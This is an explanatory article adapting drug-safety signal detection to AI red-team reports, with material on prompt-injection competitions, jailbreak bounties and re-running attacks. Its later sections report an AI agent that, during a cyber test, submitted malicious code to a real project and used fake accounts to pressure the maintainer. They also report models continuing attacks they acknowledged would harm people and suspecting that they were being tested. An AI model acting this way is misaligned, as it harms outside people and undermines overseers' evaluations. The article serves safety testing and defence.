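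The approximate Z-test did worse with misleading reports. At a β of 1.6, when most reports came from people with poor finances, it stopped after an average of 271 reports and flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.05, or almost no extra harm. This is consistent with the bound, which at a b of 2.7 guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.6 / 2.7, or 0.59, which is no evidence of harm.

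### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential tests to 137,154 posts on the Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. These posts are closer to an open red team pool, because nobody had sorted them into categories beforehand. A program learned 64 recurring features of the posts, such as using ChatGPT as a therapist. One test checked whether these features still described new posts well. When they did not, which happened only three times, the program learned a new set. Other tests checked whether a particular feature had become at least 5% more common.

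With α at 10%, the earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, five months after the release of GPT-4o and six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. But the features learned in March 2023 never produced an alert, even though one of them was explicitly about therapy. They probably did not capture later posts on the subject well enough for the sequential test to detect a pattern.

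As with myocarditis, the researchers chose therapy when they already knew the outcome. The posts were also not all complaints, since 20% of those about therapy but not companionship described a positive effect on the person's life. The alert therefore detected a change in what people wrote about, and someone would still have had to read the posts to interpret it.

### Using the test on red team reports

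For red teaming, the groups can be model versions, languages or scenarios, and the reference share can come from the log of attempts. In the earlier example, model B had 20% of the reports of data sent to a stranger (30 of 150) and 18.2% of the attempts (4,000 of 22,000). Its share of reports is 1.1 times its share of attempts, which is below a β of 1.2. Without a log, the reference share must come from some other estimate of how much people tested each model.

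Organisers can also estimate b instead of assuming it, by having judges check a random sample of each model's unsubmitted attempts. The share of harmful actions that gets reported can differ greatly between models. If an analyst of the 2026 prompt injection competition counted only successes as reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have 2.2 times as many reports per confirmed harmful action as Claude Opus 4.5 (53% against 24%).

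Small groups take longer to flag. In the earlier betting example, a model with 10% of attempts and 40% of reports set off the alarm after about 84 reports. A language with 2% of attempts and 8% of reports is just as over-represented, but would need about 470 reports. A very large group, such as a model with 60% of attempts, can never have a share of reports 1.75 times its share of attempts, because that would be 105% of reports.

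Like the PRR, the test misses a weakness that every model shares equally. Organisers can catch such a weakness by betting on attempts instead of reports and replacing βq with the earlier limit of one leak per 1,000 attempts. At the maximum stake, each leak roughly doubles the money and each harmless attempt reduces it by 0.1%. With an α of 5% and one model, the alarm sounds at $20. If the model leaks in 1% of attempts, the money would reach $20 after about 500 attempts.

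### Copied attacks and model updates

The simplest form of the model assumes that reports are independent, but the betting test's guarantee only requires that the chance of the next report coming from any given harmless group is at most βq, whatever reports have already arrived. Copied attacks break this condition because once someone finds a template that works on one model, the next reports are much more likely to be about that model too. In the earlier example, where each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, 18 variations of one template in a row would turn $1 into $427 and set off the alarm.

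Organisers can reduce this problem by counting only each person's first report of a failure type. The reference share then has to change, because someone who makes 4,000 attempts can contribute only one report. A reasonable approximation is to calculate how each person divided their attempts between models, then average those shares. This makes the test slower. Analysts should also count a known template only once, however many people submit it.

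Analysts should finish this matching before a report enters the test. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that most sequential methods assume data used in earlier checks will not change. If analysts later merge or recode old reports, they can't just correct the total and continue. Waiting a few days for coding and matching would avoid most such changes.

Publishing running totals can also make reports depend on one another. Dai and colleagues, in their proposal for public reporting systems, ask whether people become more likely to report a problem when they see that others have reported it. In a contest, a public count would show participants which model to attack. Organisers can avoid both effects by keeping the totals private until the test has finished.

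Model updates cause a different problem, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose the model in the betting example accounts for 10% of the first 100 reports, the same as its share of attempts. At the fixed stake, the initial $1 shrinks to about 0.2 cents. If an update then raises the model's share of reports to 40%, the alarm will take about 170 reports instead of 84, because the bets must first make up the earlier loss. Lowering the stake while the share is at 10% would reduce that loss but not remove it.

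Organisers should therefore restart the test at each update, as Dai, Garcia and colleagues suggest for the Reddit posts. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so each version needs a smaller α to keep the total chance at 5%. One way is to allow 2.5% for the first version and halve it for each later one. Even the tenth version would then need only about 181 reports to set off the alarm, compared with 84 for a single test at 5%.

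To restart the test, organisers need to know when the model changed. They can detect unannounced updates by running a fixed set of prompts every day, and restart the test when the answers change sharply. A major release is also likely to bring a burst of reports. The Reddit forum had about 700 posts a day in the week after GPT-5 came out, compared with an average of 125, and 27% of them contained complaints about the new model or what it had replaced. Such a surge affects the test if people report failures in the new version more readily than in the others, but not if every group's reports rise equally.

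## Confirming a suspected weakness and acting on it

Drug safety assessors follow up statistical signals by ranking them, reading the reports behind the most promising ones, looking for evidence that the drug caused the reaction, and deciding what to do. Red team organisers can do the same, with the advantage that they can reproduce the failure.

### Ranking signals by more than the ratio

In 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre stopped relying on disproportionality alone to choose which drug–event pairs to assess first. It adopted a score called vigiRank, which Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, put to its first real-world test. The score combines five facts about a pair:

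- the number of well-documented reports, with a vigiGrade score of at least 0.9
- the number of reports from the last three years
- the number of reports with a written narrative
- the number of countries that report the pair more often than expected
- whether the pair is disproportionate

The program gives each fact a weight, adds the results to a starting value of −3.45 and converts the total into a score:

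score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

In a fictional example, a disproportionate pair has eight reports. Three are well documented, three are recent, three have narratives, and four countries report the pair more than expected. The total is −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19. A disproportionate pair with none of the other features scores 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

In the test, assessors worked down the ranked list through 194 pairs, sent 18 to experts for thorough review, and found 6 signals, or one for every 32 pairs. Between 2009 and 2013, when assessors checked every pair that newly crossed the IC threshold, they found one for every 84 pairs. Some of the improvement may come from checking only the top of a list, which assessors could also have done with a list ranked by IC. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods, although Caster and colleagues doubt that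 this explains the difference.

To account for severity, which the vigiRank score doesn't measure, the centre considered only reactions on a WHO list of critical terms. *Generational safety profiles of BTK inhibitors*, a study of a group of cancer drugs, instead includes clinical seriousness in its ranking, along with reporting frequency, statistical strength and relevance to monitoring.

A red team version could replace countries with distinct reporters and scenarios. Organisers shouldn't copy the weights, since Caster and colleagues expect the method to work best elsewhere if analysts refit it to their own database. Refitting requires a list of confirmed weaknesses. Until organisers have one, they could list the most harmful failure types separately from the rest and sort both lists by the number of distinct reporters.

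### Stopping the drug and starting it again

Assessors next read every report of the pair, known together as the case series. They check whether the timing makes sense and whether another drug or an illness could explain the reaction. They also look for two events that come close to an experiment: a positive de-challenge, in which the reaction stops after the patient stops taking the drug, and a positive re-challenge, in which it returns when the patient takes the drug again.

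Re-challenge is among the strongest evidence of cause in drug safety, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. De-challenge is weaker because some conditions come and go by themselves, and because doctors often treat the reaction at the same time. Patients may also stop other medicines along with the suspected one. In *Correlation versus Causation?*, a study of liver damage in people taking the painkiller flupirtine, the reports for 59 of the 226 cases gave no information about other medicines. At least 32 of those 59 patients improved after stopping flupirtine, but they may have stopped other painkillers too.

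Doctors seldom attempt a re-challenge, because it could injure the patient. Only 15 of the flupirtine cases included one, and most of these happened because patients had restarted the drug without supervision. The damage returned or worsened in 13 of the 14 with a known outcome. *Drug induced pancreatitis* reviewed 713 published cases of a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas and found 190 re-challenges, of which 182 (96%) brought the condition back. That rate may be too high, since doctors are probably more likely to publish a case when the reaction returns. In VigiBase reports from Asia of skin reactions to traditional medicines, the reaction eased after withdrawal in 52.1% and recurred on re-exposure in 0.3% (*Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines*).

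Because re-challenges are so rare, assessors also look for evidence outside the reports. *A discovery and verification approach to pharmacovigilance using electronic healthcare data* proposes using health records for this purpose. An AI developer can use its old transcripts in the same way. After Claude models reached the real internet in four cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but four are too few to show how many it would miss.

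### A protocol for re-running a failure

In red teaming, re-running the prompt is the equivalent of a re-challenge. An agent that deletes files or sends emails should run on copies, with simulated tools, so that the test does no damage. The steps are:

1. **Re-run the original.** Fix the number of runs in advance, use the same settings, and have someone who doesn't know which condition a transcript came from judge each result.
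2. **Vary the wording.** Change names, order, length and language, but keep the idea of the attack.
3. **Remove the suspected trigger, then restore it.** Alternate the two versions, so that an unannounced update affects both equally.
4. **Try other models and versions.** Include models that no red teamer attacked.
5. **Report failures, runs and an interval** for every condition, including those with no failures.

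The results below are invented and continue the earlier example of an email assistant that forwarded an invoice to an address hidden in an email. The tester suspects the attack works because the hidden instruction looks like a system message.

| Condition | Failures in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, Model A | 17 | 10–26% |
| Ten rewordings, ten runs each | 14 | 8–22% |
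| Same instruction, without the system message formatting | 3 | 0.6–8.5% |
| Model A, previous version | 2 | 0.2–7.0% |
| Model B | 15 | 9–24% |

The failure persists after rewording, so a filter that blocks the exact text would not fix it. Removing the formatting cuts the rate by more than 80%, which supports the tester's suspicion, but the remaining three failures show that the formatting isn't the whole cause. The previous version of Model A rarely failed, so something in the latest release probably made the problem worse. Model B fails about as often as Model A, so a PRR comparing the two would have hidden the weakness.

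The interval for the rewordings assumes 100 independent runs. If one wording produced ten of the 14 failures, the interval understates the uncertainty about other wordings, and the tester should try more wordings instead of rerunning the same ones.

### How many runs are enough

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the number of runs *n* that a tester needs when the failure rate is *p*:

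n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 2% failure, this is 2.996 / 0.0202 = 148.3, so 149 runs.

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A tester who runs a reported prompt only ten times before closing the report has about a four in five chance of missing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. If 149 runs produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, but not that the report was false.

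Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than seeing a failure once. Three failures in 149 runs give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% interval is 0.4% to 5.8%.

### Re-running the winners of the 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from the 2026 prompt injection competition, including against the models they had originally succeeded on. Many attacks failed the second time on the same model. At least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again, a rate similar to that for much weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

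A re-run success rate of about 60% can come from a mix of attacks that usually work and attacks that rarely do. Suppose red teamers try 1,000 attacks once each, and 100 of them work in 90% of runs while the other 900 work in 5%. About 135 will succeed. If testers re-run those 135 once, about 83 (62%) will succeed again. Running each of the 135 attacks 20 times would separate the reliable ones from those that succeeded by chance.

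Attacks that had beaten a robust model were the most likely to work on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries against the other models. With so few attacks, each of those percentages has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 points. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus, although they succeeded in 25% to 64% of tries against more vulnerable models.

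Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on Opus exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so some of these attacks may have already worked on other models before anyone tried them on Opus. In either case, testers looking for a weakness that many models share should start with attacks that beat the strongest model.

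### Replaying a single incident

A single case can also support a detailed investigation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents with internet access on a hacking challenge, which it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations (UK AISI's *Incident Report*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%.

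In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have done this because it mistakenly believed they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by editing the summary of earlier work that the model would read just before submitting the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools without internet access.

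After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions, so correcting the belief was not enough to stop the behaviour. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, interval roughly 3% to 31%).

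The researchers then tested other models and situations. Six of the seven models in the replay often continued the attack while saying, when asked, that it would hurt real people. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer.

Three of those four had often continued the attack in the replay. One likely reason is that the replay started with an attack already under way, whereas in the new scenarios each model had to come up with one. A low rate is also not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the scenarios, but when it gave up, its written reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task. It might behave worse where an attack is easier.

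### What the OLMo event paid for

Organisers can ask red teamers to do some of this confirmation themselves. *To Err is AI* describes how the 2024 OLMo event tried this with people who had never done it before. OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published a model card, which described what the model was for and how well it worked. Participants had to show that the model's behaviour contradicted the card. A panel judged each report on whether the flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and in violation of the documentation.

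Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund. The panel sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, usually because a report contained one example of an already known kind of failure, with no evidence that it was systematic. The platform logged every prompt and response, so participants couldn't improve their case by submitting only the failures. But it had no tool for labelling responses as safe or unsafe, so participants had to describe their judgements in free text. The organisers considered such a tool the most useful thing they could add.

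Many participants were hackers, who were used to proving a point with one working attack. To keep them interested, the panel introduced two bounties during the first day, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many single examples of jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. At $50 each, 200 of them would have used up the fund. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and accepted them only with evidence of a more general failure.

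One security engineer went through all of these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, then earned some small bounties, then was frustrated again when the rules changed. He later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, which brought his total to $2,350. The organisers believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but limiting it. One person's experience is weak evidence for how to set prizes, but the unlimited reward clearly led to a flood of jailbreaks.

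While reviewing submissions, the panel also found a cause that no single report had identified. WildGuard, OLMo's safety filter, had a more permissive setting than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of issuing a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reported jailbreaks resulted from this setting. Testers who blamed the language model alone might have retrained it when changing the setting would have solved much of the problem.

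The panel's main remedy was to change the documentation. When a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, the panel added a statement that the model was not intended for legal advice. This may help developers who read the model card, but the model can still invent court cases for people who haven't read it.

### When one case is enough

Organisers shouldn't require systematic evidence for every failure, though the OLMo panel was right to ask for it with jailbreaks. If an agent wipes a company's backups, and does it again when testers repeat the task on a copy of the system, the developer needs to fix it even if the PRR is not above 2 and nobody else reported it. Drug safety makes a similar exception for a single confirmed re-challenge with no other plausible cause, which can serve as a "sentinel" case that carries unusual weight by itself.

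Drug regulators also treat certainty about the cause and the need for a warning as separate questions. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* found that signals with a positive de-challenge and re-challenge (the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when they restarted it) were linked to additions to a medicine's list of side effects, but not to new warnings for doctors. Doctors may not need a warning about a common, mild reaction, even when its cause is certain. They may need one before the proof is complete if the reaction is life-threatening and they can prevent it by acting promptly.

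Severe failures that testers can't reproduce are harder to judge. Suppose an agent carries out a million file management tasks a day and wipes the backups in 0.01% of them. That would happen 100 times a day, but a tester would need almost 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The developer should first limit the damage, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete backups, and then look for the cause. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, months before it published the replay, and no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

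### Patterns, single complaints and a rollback

Confirmed evidence doesn't always lead to action, and how recipients handle reports may be part of the reason. Dai and colleagues compare VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Officials monitor VAERS for vaccines with unusually many reports of one reaction, and they follow up on a pattern with further research or a public notice. The bureau instead passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Customers may get their problem solved, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, even though several academic studies have found such patterns.

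A developer that answers each red teamer, blocks the reported prompt and closes the report handles its reports like the bureau. It could deal with 30 reports of one weakness without noticing that they had a common cause.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that a pattern of complaints can lead to action without a formal system. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of the complaints and showed that many kinds of users shared them. The problem was also funny or alarming enough to spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe "spiritual delusions" during long conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these stories, but OpenAI took no comparable public action.

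The contrast doesn't prove that counting made the difference. OpenAI could undo the update by restoring the previous version, but the delusions had often been developing for weeks and had no such simple fix. Even so, a failure that badly affects a few people is unlikely to go viral, so noticing it depends more on someone collecting the reports.

Statistical evidence can also fail to lead to a visible fix. Mozilla collected data from volunteers' browsers in 2020 and 2021 and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted seeing. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. By contrast, FairFare, a project that pools drivers' data on ride-hailing wages, directly affected legislation.

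Dai and colleagues define a reporting system as including a commitment to act when the reports meet some condition. Red team organisers could agree on the condition and the response with developers before an exercise starts. For example, a developer could promise to investigate any failure that testers reproduce in more than 1% of runs across several wordings, and to restrict the agent's permissions within a day if the harm is severe. An outside organiser can't change the model, so it would also need an agreed date for publishing the result if the developer does nothing.

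### Retesting after a fix

The developer should first repeat the original protocol on the changed model, with enough runs to detect the old failure rate. In the earlier record, the email assistant failed in 4 of 25 runs. If the changed model has no failures in 25 runs, testers can rule out only failure rates above 11%. With no failures in 149 runs, they can rule out rates above 2%.

Testers should also keep some wordings of an attack secret from the developer. If the developer trains the model on every known wording, a perfect result may show only that the model has learned those wordings. New red teamers should then try to get around the fix. In the competition's re-runs, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the stored attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants never had a chance to adapt their attacks to the newer model.

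A fix can also break something useful. An email assistant that refuses to forward anything would never send an invoice to a stranger, but it would also refuse legitimate requests. Testers should therefore include ordinary requests and count how many the model still completes. They should also retest other known failures, in case the change made any of them worse.

Testers of recent models have to consider whether the model recognises the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of the simulated scenarios. Later Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decrease came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate is also hard to interpret. Testers should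 publish a model's failure rate together with how often it expresses such suspicions, and make the simulations more realistic where they can.

The tests should stay in use after the developer fixes the original model, because the same weakness can appear in a later model or in another company's. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks before its release and found that it carried them out more often than two earlier OpenAI models (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).
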